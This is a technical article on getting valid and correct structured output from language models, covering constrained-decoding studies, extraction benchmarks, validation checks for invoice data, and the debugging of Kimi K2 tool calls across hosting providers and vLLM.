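Enforcing a format usually helps small models on tasks that mostly involve copying. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Akash Chavan tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including generating JSON, calling functions and extracting data from a receipt and a business card. Chavan scored validity separately from content. The content score measured whether field values were correct or, for function calls, whether the model called the right functions with the required arguments present.

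| Model | Valid without enforcement | Valid with enforcement | Content without enforcement | Content with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 14 tasks, a score of 78.6% means three failed, so the percentages are coarse. But the failures persisted under repeated sampling, so they are unlikely to come from one unlucky run.

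Without enforcement, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini extracted the prices from the receipt correctly but wrote them as text or with a dollar sign. Enforcing the format raised their content scores on this task from 0 to 1, so part of the improvement in content scores came from corrected formatting.

Another task needed two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B made only the search call, with or without enforcement, and scored 0.2 each time. The schema required at least one call, so one call was valid. A stricter schema could force a second call but could not ensure that the email made sense. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

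Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured how much accuracy small models lose when a format is enforced. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 synthetic problems with exact answers, covering arithmetic, letter puzzles, object tracking, logic and simple tool use. Ray compared a prompt asking for JSON with an enforced schema that had only an answer field.

| Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Answer-only schema enforced |
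|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, readable or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement nearly halved the number of right answers but barely changed how many of them a program could use. The failures changed more. Without enforcement, 38.5% of responses failed the format check, and a program could have retried them. With enforcement, almost all of the wrong answers would have passed the check.

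Enforcing the format lowered accuracy for both Qwen models but raised it for SmolLM2, which produced poor JSON without enforcement.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task with 200 requests, such as a 30-minute meeting with a named person. Qwen2.5 1.5B produced valid output every time with either method, but 91.5% of its calls were correct when the prompt asked for the format and only 48.0% were correct when the format was enforced. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. One call had a duration of 180 minutes instead of 30, and a calendar program would have accepted it.

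This result needs replication, because Ray does not explain why the duration field failed so often. The prompt template in the paper's appendix names the tool but none of the fields, yet the unenforced responses matched a detailed schema every time. That would be surprising unless those runs received more instructions than the template shows. If they did, the comparison may have the same flaw that Kurt found in Tam and colleagues' prompts.

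### Why extraction and reasoning differ, and what helps

Extraction usually means copying something that is already in the prompt. The Harlow invoice total, `1240.50`, is printed there, so the model can find it without working anything out. A schema takes away little here and can prevent some errors, such as a price written as text. Classification is similar, since a fixed list of labels rules out answers that are not on it. Tam and colleagues think this is why JSON mode helped with the diagnoses.

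In a reasoning task, the model needs the text it writes before the answer to get the answer right, and requiring structured output tends to shorten that text. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured responses were shorter than the free-text response to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

The distinction applies to individual fields, not whole applications. If a supplier lists 14 items but no total, the model has to add up the prices to fill in `total`. It also has to calculate a due date given as "30 days from the end of the month".

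The simplest fix is to add a field for the working and put it first:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "working": {"type": "string"},
    "total": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["working", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The developer should check that the reasoning field comes back before the answer. The extra field uses some output tokens, and the receiving program can ignore it. In a smaller experiment, Ray found accuracy of 26.8% with an answer-only schema and 36.5% when the schema also asked for a rationale. But a reasoning field does not remove the whole loss. Models still lost accuracy with Lee and colleagues' formats, which had a reasoning field before the answer, and with Reddy and colleagues' MATH schema, which had a list of steps.

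Separating answering from formatting works better. The model first answers in free text, and a second request converts the answer to JSON under an enforced schema. Accuracy in Ray's small experiment reached 40.7% this way. In Lee and colleagues' tests of downloadable models, the two-step method significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. It also recovered part of the loss in writing quality. The second call roughly doubles the tokens and lengthens the wait. It can also introduce mistakes, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B, and it will format a wrong answer without correcting it.

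Formatting a draft is easier than writing it, so a smaller model can often do the formatting. In Reddy and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that formatted them together scored about 91%, compared with 86% for a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote directly into the schema.

Models that reason before answering can solve the task and then format the answer within one request, because the schema applies only to the final answer. Reasoning first nearly eliminated the accuracy loss on Lee and colleagues' reasoning tasks. It improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11, and it did not help with writing. With a hosted model that always reasons first, such as GPT-6 Astra, most pipelines probably don't need a separate free-text call if the output cap leaves room for the reasoning.

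Mercer Dental could settle the question for its own invoices with the 50 that its accountant has already checked. It would run them with the schema enforced and with the schema only described in the prompt, then count the records with the right values in each set. Counting only the records that parse would always favor enforcement.

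## The Structured Output Benchmark: valid JSON with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 21 models fill in records correctly from three kinds of source. Mercer Dental's 50 checked invoices would show this for one model and one kind of record. Each test record in the benchmark has a source text, a question, a JSON Schema and a reference answer. People wrote the reference answers, and a Gemini model checked them for missing or unsupported values.

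The benchmark includes 5,000 records based on Wikipedia paragraphs from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from more than one paragraph. Another 209 use PDF documents, including dense tables and old scans, and 115 use meetings of 15 to 85 minutes. Every model received the documents and meetings as text, so the scores do not depend on how well it reads images or understands speech. In the main runs, the prompt contained the schema, but nothing forced the output to follow it.

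### Scoring one record by hand

Three of the benchmark's seven measures matter most here. The pass rate is the share of responses that parse and match the schema. Value accuracy is the share of values in the reference answer that the response reproduces exactly and in the same position. The perfect-response rate is the share of responses that match the whole reference record.

Singh and colleagues show how the scoring works with a short record about a film director. The reference answer is:

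```json
{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American", "is_alive": false}
```

The model returns:

```json
{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "United States", "is_alive": false}
```

The response parses and fits the schema, so it passes. Two of its three values match, which gives a value accuracy of 67%. It does not count as a perfect response because one value does not match.

The Harlow invoice gets the same three scores if the model returns the net amount, 1033.75, as the total. An editor would accept "United States", but the incorrect total would lead the practice to pay the wrong amount.

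A response scores zero for value accuracy if it fails the schema check or, on the Wikipedia records, if its fields differ too much from the reference. One schema asks for six values: the names and nationalities of two directors, whether the nationalities match, and the reasoning. A response that omits one director scores zero even if its other four values are right.

### The scores

The table combines the three sources for six of the 21 models, but its perfect-response rate excludes the meetings, where no model got more than 0.9% of records entirely right.

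| Model | Passes the schema check | Values right | Whole record right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 79.6% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Interfaze-Beta | 96.7% | 79.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate of any model, yet about one value in five did not match and fewer than half of its records were entirely right. If each value were right 79.8% of the time independently, a record with four values would be entirely right 41% of the time. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than that even though many records have more than four values, so its errors probably cluster in certain records.

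These combined figures mostly describe the Wikipedia records, which carry 93% of the weight. The sources differ a great deal when scored separately.

| Source | Average length in tokens | Best value accuracy | GPT-5.4's value accuracy | GPT-5.4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 919 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Documents | 527 | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 54.6% | 92.0% |
| Meetings | 7,373 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 18.0% | 86.9% |

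Newer models have barely changed the results. In Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, a later version with 29 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with a value accuracy of 82.0% overall and 84.5% on Wikipedia text. GPT-5.5 scores 79.5%, slightly below GPT-5.4. The best scores for documents and meetings are the same as before.

### How much of the gap is real

Some of the mismatches are harmless. Singh and colleagues list responses that lost credit for writing "First of December" instead of "December 1st", or for leaving the prefix "ISBN:" off a book number. Others are plainly wrong, such as a model returning "25 to 35" when the target market discussed in a meeting was people aged 15 to 35.

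The benchmark also has a softer measure, called faithfulness, which gives partial credit for shared words, but it does not separate the two kinds of mismatch either. "United States" shares no words with "American" and scores zero, while "25 to 35" scores 57% against "15 to 35 years". On the meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% for faithfulness and 23.7% for value accuracy, so wording probably explains part of its low value accuracy. A correct list in a different order also loses credit for every item that moved.

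As in Tenckhoff and colleagues' benchmark, free-text fields lower the exact-match scores. The schema for the two directors, for example, requires a `reasoning` field. Singh and colleagues do not report scores by type of field, so readers cannot tell from the 46.9% how often GPT-5.4 would get every name, date and number right.

The reference answers also contain mistakes. Singh and colleagues checked five random samples of 100 Wikipedia records and estimate that about 3% still have errors. Cleanlab's *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* reports that every public benchmark the company examined had many wrong reference answers, though Cleanlab makes software for finding such errors.

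Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, arguing that extraction mostly copies what is already in the text. That argument is less convincing for questions that combine two paragraphs, such as whether two directors share a nationality. The researchers could only reduce GPT-5's reasoning to a minimum, and it still scored below GPT-4.1 on value accuracy. But the results provide little evidence about models that always reason, such as GPT-6 Astra.

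Employees of the company behind Interfaze-Beta created the benchmark, and that model ranked sixth overall. Its value accuracy rose from 79.5% to 80.5% in the later leaderboard, possibly after an update to the model. The company has published the data and scoring code, so others can check the ranking.

None of this closes the gap between valid JSON and correct values. Enforcing the schema did not close it either, as it changed value accuracy by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points in a test of three models on the meetings.

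### StructEval and ExtractBench

Other benchmarks with similar aims measure different things, and their main scores are easy to misread. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 tasks in 18 formats, from JSON and YAML to web pages and diagrams. GPT-4o had the best average score, 76.0, and the best downloadable model, Qwen3-4B, had 67.0. The university where much of the work took place announced the results under the headline *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times*.

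For text formats, 20% of a task's score depends on whether the output parses and 80% on the share of required elements present. For visual formats, 70% depends on a second model's answers to questions about the rendered picture. An average of 75 therefore does not mean that a quarter of the outputs failed, since every output could be three-quarters right. In one example task, a model writes metadata for a fictional article, and the scoring rules check that fields such as `publication.year` exist. Because the article is fictional, there is no correct year to check against. Most models scored above 90% on generating JSON, and the weak results came from formats such as TOML, used for configuration files, and SVG, used for drawings.

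*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction from 35 PDFs with five schemas, and its scoring avoids one of the Structured Output Benchmark's weaknesses. Each field has its own rule, such as an exact match for an identifier, a small tolerance for an amount, or a judgement by another model for a name. "ABC Corp" can therefore match "ABC Corporation", while a wrong account number still fails. The scoring also distinguishes values the model left out from values it invented.

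Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got only 4.6% of the fields right, mostly because much of their output was invalid. Of the 210 responses, 107 were valid, and none of those were for the seven company financial reports, which have a 369-field schema and account for 84% of all the fields scored. In the valid responses, 72.9% of fields were right, though the models may have produced valid output mainly on the easier documents. Turning on the providers' schema enforcement lowered the number of valid responses to 77, partly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema.

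The usual failure therefore depends on the size of the task. With short records, nearly every response is valid and the errors are in the values. Output that runs to 24,000 tokens often fails before anyone can check its values.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) built an unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, with 370 business documents and newer models. Their own company's product had the best score, 95.6%, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 93.6%. They rewrote field descriptions that allowed more than one reasonable answer, which probably helps explain why these scores are so much higher. Scores still fell as documents got longer, mostly because models left out whole records. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50.

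### Microsoft's shift-log summariser

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into a summary for the incoming crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The paper reports that all of the prototype's outputs were valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which specifies what each summary must contain. Required sections lacked some of their fields or held empty lists, so a crew member would have seen no pending tasks, whether or not there were any.

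The prototype sent the whole log to a model in one prompt and asked for the whole summary. To fix it, the engineers listed every output field in a spreadsheet and marked whether its value already existed in the input. Over half did, including timestamps, entry numbers and severity levels. They then divided the work into four steps:

1. Ordinary code copies the existing values from the log.
2. The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in only the fields that need interpretation. It labels each answer with the entry's number.
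3. Code merges the two sets. If the model returned a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and records the conflict.
4. The model links each conclusion to the log entries that support it.

On 15 synthetic logs, this raised the share of summaries that met the contract from 0% to 47%. The engineers then compared the failures with their inputs and found that in every failing case the operator had logged no system conditions. The software could not distinguish an uneventful shift from a missing section. They changed the code to write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and compliance rose to 73% and then 100%.

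The 100% measures whether the required content is present, not whether the model's judgements are right. If the model overlooks a task in the handover note, the summary will state that the review found no follow-ups, which is worse than an empty list because it looks like a finding. Microsoft also notes that the logs were synthetic and no subject experts had confirmed how the engineers classified the fields.

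Mercer Dental's software can copy less, because suppliers lay out their invoices differently. It can still take the sender's address and the arrival time from the email, and the supplier's registered name and payment details from its own records.

### Checks for value errors

Interfaze describes value accuracy as "the share of fields a downstream system can trust". But if 80% of the values are correct, the program receiving them cannot identify which ones without checks that use information from outside the response or from elsewhere in the record.

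| Check | Error in the Harlow record that it catches | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic between fields | Net amount given as the total | Wrong date; net and tax swapped |
| Match with the source text | A total of 1,420.50, which is not on the invoice | Net amount given as the total |
| Lookup in the supplier list | "Mercer Dental" as the supplier | The name of another real supplier |
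| Second extraction | A slip in only one of the two | A mistake that both make |
| Human review of a sample | Any error the reviewer notices | Errors in records outside the sample |

**Arithmetic.** The `adds_up` rule passes if the model swaps the net amount and the tax, because 206.75 + 1,033.75 is still 1,240.50. A rule that the tax must be 20% of the net amount would catch the swap, but would also reject invoices with zero-rated items. Other documents allow similar checks. For example, one in the benchmark reports that a school has 72 staff, 53 of them teachers, and gives the teachers' share as 73.6%, which is 53 divided by 72.

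To check extracted values, a program can search the invoice for each one, after converting dates and numbers to one format. This catches invented values but not values taken from the wrong place. It can also miss a misread date, because 04/03/2026 matches both 4 March and 3 April.

Long lists cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to arrange 48 records into nested JSON, such as students within classes within schools. Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Nearly all the misplaced values the researchers could trace had moved with the rest of their record, so a student could appear in the wrong class with the right name and grade. Three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters were correct on every new test when the researchers sorted the input into the output's order and had the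 models write each record under its full path instead of nesting it.

Asking the model where it found each value would strengthen this check, but current tools locate values poorly. In Zhang and Lyjak's benchmark, the best system scored 84.9% for giving the right value and the right page, and 46.4% for giving the right value and the right position on the page.

**Lookups.** Mercer Dental has a list of its suppliers, so its software can reject a name that isn't on it. This catches the customer's name in the supplier field, which a search of the invoice would miss. It also stops invoices from new suppliers, which the bookkeeper should probably see anyway. However, a lookup accepts any name on the list, even if it's the wrong one. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026), which tested models on choosing entries from a catalogue, puts these errors in a separate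 category from invented names, which a lookup catches.

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) gave 300 restaurant orders to four downloadable models with an enforced schema. Every response fitted the schema, but the share of orders that were exactly right ranged from 2.0% to 81.3%. A menu lookup would catch some of the errors, such as when one model accepted pineapple on a burger, which the menu did not offer. It would miss others. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and the model ordered avocado on both, which the menu allowed. Li advises developers to refuse an order that fails a check and ask the customer, and not to repair it automatically where safety is at stake.

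**A second extraction.** The software can run another model on the same invoice and compare the records field by field. Repeating the request with the same model is a weaker test, because a repeated wrong answer looks like agreement. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues found that systems from the same family share mistakes, so they used several from different families to build their reference answers for real documents. They accepted a value when all the systems agreed and investigated the rest. Sometimes the field description was at fault, for instance when "date" could mean either the invoice date or the due date. A second extraction roughly doubles the cost, and the program must convert names to a standard form before comparing them, or differences such as "Harlow Paper" and "Harlow Paper Ltd" will raise false alarms.

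**Human review.** A person who compares records with their invoices can find any kind of error, but only in the records they read. If Mercer Dental's bookkeeper checks 100 of 10,000 records at random, about 99% of the errors will be in the records left unchecked. The sample is more useful for estimating how common errors are. If 3% of records were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100}$), so a clean sample is good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. It is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a clean sample 37% of the time.

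The sample has to include records that passed every automatic check, because the software would otherwise pay those without anyone looking. The bookkeeper should read the invoice before seeing the model's answer, since it is easy to accept a plausible number that is already filled in. Large payments justify a full review.

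## Kimi K2: the same model on different hosts, and broken tool calls

A bad response may look like the model's mistake but be the fault of the company running it. Kimi K2 is a well-documented case. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that trained it, lets anyone download the model, and more than a dozen companies have sold access to it. In Moonshot's tests of 15 November 2025, the share of tool calls that matched their schema ranged from 72% to 100% across hosts offering the same model.

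### From a tool definition to a structured message

A developer who wants a model to use tools sends a list of them with the request. Each has a name, a description and a JSON Schema for its arguments. Mercer Dental's software might offer a tool named `record_invoice`, with the three fields of the Harlow schema. The call then takes three steps on the host's side:

1. A template writes the tool definitions, the earlier messages and the new message into one long text. It puts special marker tokens between the parts and ends with the markers that open the assistant's turn.
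2. The model continues this text. To call a tool, it writes an opening marker, the tool's name, the arguments in JSON and closing markers.
3. A parser finds the markers in the output and builds the structured message that the caller receives.

For the Harlow invoice, Kimi K2's raw output would look like this, with descriptions in place of the markers:

```
(calls begin) (call begins) functions.record_invoice:0 (arguments begin)
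{"supplier": "Harlow Paper Ltd", "date": "2026-03-04", "total": 1240.50}
(call ends) (calls end)
```

The second part of the first line is the call's ID, made up of the word `functions`, the tool's name and a counter. From this text, the parser produces roughly the following:

```json
{
  "finish_reason": "tool_calls",
  "tool_calls": [{
    "id": "functions.record_invoice:0",
    "function": {
      "name": "record_invoice",
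      "arguments": "{\"supplier\": \"Harlow Paper Ltd\", \"date\": \"2026-03-04\", \"total\": 1240.50}"
    }
  }]
}
```

The caller sees only this final form, so a fault in any of the steps looks like bad output from the model. If the template garbles the prompt, the model may answer in prose, and if the parser misses the markers, the call arrives as ordinary text. The second fault happened to a developer posting as CaryH, who was running K2 on vLLM 0.10.0. The answer contained the raw markers and a request for the weather in Beijing, but the weather function never ran. NVIDIA's *Tool-Calling Reliability for Local Inference* describes the same symptom in models running on a user's own computer.

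Sometimes the model itself causes the failure. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they called the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. Older Claude models did not do this with the same schema.

The host must get the template and parser right for each model. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, whoever runs the server must enable tool calling and name a parser. Newer models have made this harder. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot replaced the usual text template with a Python program that builds the prompt token by token. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says vLLM had to implement both that program's logic and a matching parser.

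### Moonshot's Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* after users complained about K2's tool calls. It sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. The verifier defines two measures.

The first, trigger similarity, measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If Moonshot's service makes a call on $M$ requests, the host makes one on $H$, and both do so on $B$, the score is

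$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{H + M}$$

The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool-call responses whose arguments fit the schema. The table gives both measures for some of the companies and for vLLM, a free serving program.

| Host | K2-0905: similarity | K2-0905: schema accuracy | K2 Thinking: similarity | K2 Thinking: schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 100% | reference | 100% |
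| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% | at least 73% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 100% | at least 73% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 76.0% | at least 73% | 87.2% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% | at least 73% | 84.6% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | not listed | not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | not listed | not listed |

The thresholds of 80% and 73% allow for randomness. Moonshot ran the tests with sampling on, and when it repeated them on its own service, the similarity between runs averaged only 84% for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. A similarity of 80% therefore does not mean that a fifth of the host's decisions were wrong.

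Scores well below the thresholds do indicate a fault. Nebius made 644 calls and Moonshot 1,274, so Nebius's score of 50.6% means that both made a call on about 485 of the same requests. Nebius's copy missed about 62% of the calls that Moonshot's made. Chutes's copy of K2 Thinking made too many calls. It made a call on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, nearly twice as many as Moonshot's service, and about 1,750 of those were on requests where Moonshot's made none.

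A host's result on one model is also a poor guide to its result on another. DeepInfra's calls were all valid on K2-0905, but about one in eight failed on K2 Thinking.

Schema accuracy can make a host look more reliable than it is because it counts only the responses that arrive as tool calls. In the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, Groq's staff said that when a model tried and failed to make a call, Groq would now return an error so that the customer's program could retry. Schema accuracy leaves out calls that end in an error, which could be part of the reason Groq scored 100% for schema accuracy and only 69.5% for similarity.

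Moonshot competes with these hosts in selling access to K2. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes Moonshot's own service alongside the results, which use that service as the reference. But Moonshot also gave five competitors 100% for schema accuracy on K2-0905, and it published the test script and half of the requests, so hosts can dispute their scores.

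### Debugging K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running the verifier on K2-0905 with vLLM 0.11.0. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a schema error, and the engineer wanted to match it.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that fitted the schema | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
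| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

Most of the failures in the first run were tool calls that the model never made. About 93% of responses ended with the finish reason `stop`, compared with 67% on Moonshot's service.

The engineer suspected the template and tested it by generating the prompt text outside vLLM and sending it to a simpler endpoint that only continues a given text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the model was sound and vLLM was building the wrong prompt.

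K2's template function adds the markers that open the assistant's turn only if the caller passes the setting `add_generation_prompt`. The function's definition did not name this setting but accepted it through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security, vLLM passes only the arguments that a function names, so it dropped the setting without an error. The prompt therefore ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text. Moonshot fixed this by naming the setting in the definition. The engineer also proposed changing vLLM to pass standard settings of this kind.

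When an assistant message contains only a tool call, its text field is empty. vLLM converted this empty text to its standard internal form, a list with one empty text item. K2's template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list literally into the prompt, and every later turn of the conversation contained a stray line such as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. Moonshot changed the template to check whether it has received plain text or a list.

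vLLM's parser was too strict about tool-call IDs. K2 sometimes wrote `search:2` when its format requires `functions.search:2`. The parser split the ID at the full stop and took the second half, so an ID without a full stop caused an error, and vLLM discarded the call even though its name and arguments were readable. According to the Kimi team, the model was imitating malformed IDs in the conversation history. Moonshot's service renames such IDs before the model sees them, but hosts had no such step. The test requests themselves contained malformed IDs, which Moonshot says came from its own service. The remedy is to rename old IDs before each request. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser.

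After these fixes, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007. (The account's text gives 971, probably from a different run.) But schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, because the repaired system made many more calls and some were invalid. A host that looked only at schema accuracy would have concluded that the fixes had made things worse. The number of completed requests didn't reflect the improvement either, as it stayed at 3,997 out of 4,000.

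According to the account, the remaining errors were calls for tools that the current request did not offer. For example, the model called an image generator that had been available earlier in the conversation but no longer was. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to permit only the names of the tools in the request. vLLM had nothing equivalent for K2 at the time. Moonshot's November table shows six entries between 72% and 76%, including vLLM and SGLang, so several hosts were probably running K2 without such a component.

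vLLM later closed this gap. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* reports that version 0.31 added constrained decoding for tool calls and that newer Kimi and DeepSeek models reach 100% schema accuracy with it. Blanco (2026), in *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling*, gives Ubicloud's earlier figure for Kimi K2.6 as 92%, on vLLM 0.28. Ubicloud sells cloud services and had been maintaining its own modified vLLM to get the same result.

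### Calls that never start

Constrained decoding makes a tool call valid once the model starts one, but it does not make the model start one. Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* describes this problem with Kimi K2.5, a later model that reasons before it answers. Under heavy load, some responses ended while the model was still reasoning about which tool to use, with a finish reason of `stop` or `length` and no tool call. According to Fireworks, a developer would see the tool call 99% of the time and get nothing useful the other 1%.

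This happened because the model could write the token that ends a response before the tool-call grammar took effect. Much as in XGrammar-2, that grammar applied only once the model reached a trigger in the text. Fireworks now blocks the end token and the other special tokens during the reasoning when a request uses this kind of grammar. Moonshot's own service has a similar rule.

Two of Fireworks' other faults resemble the earlier ones. When a developer sent back a conversation with an assistant message whose reasoning field was `null`, the template could print "None" into the prompt as if someone had written it. Fireworks now removes the empty field first. On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned status 200 with an empty body instead of the "too many requests" error, so programs that retry only after an error did not retry.

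Hosts other than Fireworks have also returned failures as successes. Li, He and colleagues tested hosts of open models in late 2025 and rated empty responses with status 200 as very frequent, but did not publish counts (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts and so benefits if hosts differ. They declare this as a possible conflict of interest.

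Fireworks also has a commercial interest in its account, where it advertises K2.5 as cheaper and faster on its service than closed models. It does admit one problem it has not solved, which is that K2.5's output remained unstable when the model combined reasoning with tool calls. Fireworks believes the cause is in the model.

In *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), NVIDIA tried to determine whether failed tool calls came from the model or from Dynamo, its software for serving models. On 5 June 2026, Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 test requests on the released version of Dynamo. NVIDIA attributed 18 failures to its parser and related code, three to timeouts and one to the model or the engine running it. In many cases, the tool-call markers ended up in the reasoning text and the structured call was missing. On the development version, the model failed only two requests, both on a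 task where it asked for clarification when it should have searched.

The same tests found a fault that can change values. When Gemma 4 31B had to pass a database query containing text that resembled a marker, the query arrived cut off before that text. The call had the right structure, so a schema check would not catch the error.

### Moonshot's 2026 verifier

Moonshot replaced the verifier in 2026, when it released K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many of the poor benchmark scores users reported came from the wrong sampling settings. The company had responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model reasons. A top-p of 0.95 limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

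The new verifier has six tests. The first checks that a host enforces these settings, and a host must pass it before the others run. Two use images, and one uses long math problems, which can expose numerical errors that short tasks miss. The fifth repeats the tool-call measures from 2025. The sixth is a coding benchmark that Moonshot has not released. All six take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is practical for a host but too much for most customers.

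Hosts disagree with Moonshot about the settings. Fireworks uses Moonshot's values as defaults but lets developers change them, because developers expect that option.

### Checking a host before and after choosing it

A customer can compare hosts without running Moonshot's whole suite. Mercer Dental could send its 50 checked invoices to each host it is considering, with its own `record_invoice` schema, and count missing calls, invalid calls and wrong values separately. Some requests should continue a conversation that already includes tool calls, since Fireworks found that most failures appear only after several rounds. Others should need no tool, to catch a host that calls one every time.

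As with the stored test prompts, fifty requests will reveal a broken template but can easily miss a rare fault. Faults that occur only under load may never appear in a test run when traffic is low.

General benchmarks are a poor test of whether a host reproduces a model faithfully. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far hosts' output departed from a reference copy of the model, and found little detectable connection with the hosts' accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Wu and colleagues work for Tencent, which also sells cloud services.

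The customer's own software can also drop information between turns. Red Hat (2026), which builds an API server that sits between applications and models, warns that such a layer can do this without any test failing. It recommends running a tool-calling benchmark through the full software stack and directly against the host, then comparing the scores.

A developer who has chosen a host should name it in every request, because routing services such as OpenRouter can send two identical requests to different companies. Moonshot tested most of the hosts through OpenRouter, and its test script has an option that restricts OpenRouter to one host. Naming the host removes one source of variation, but that host's machines can still differ numerically, and the host can introduce new bugs.

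Faults are easier to trace if the program logs the host, finish reason, token count and full text of each response, including any reasoning the API returns. A sudden rise in the share of responses with the finish reason `stop` would have revealed the first vLLM fault within hours. Searching the stored text for tool names and marker fragments finds calls that a parser missed.

The program also has to notice when a call is absent. Many agents treat a response without a tool call as the final answer and stop, so an invoice that produces no call simply disappears. Mercer Dental's developer could add a second tool, `not_an_invoice`, and tell the model to call exactly one of the two for every attachment. The program can then compare the counts:

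```python
choice = response.choices[0]
calls = choice.message.tool_calls or []
if len(calls) != len(attachments):
    raise MissingToolCall(choice.finish_reason, choice.message.content)
```

`MissingToolCall` is a developer-defined error, and the retry loop can handle it like a failed validation. The comparison also catches a model that makes only one call for three attachments. In NVIDIA's tests, GPT-OSS 120B similarly made a single call when the prompt required several.

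Many APIs have a setting that requires at least one tool call. It is worth switching on, but Fireworks saw responses end early even on requests that required a tool, so the count is still necessary. The program should treat an empty body with status 200 like an overload error and wait before retrying. The remaining errors on vLLM were calls to tools that the request had not offered, so the program should check each call's name against its own list of tools before it checks the arguments.

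## Ten identical runs at temperature zero

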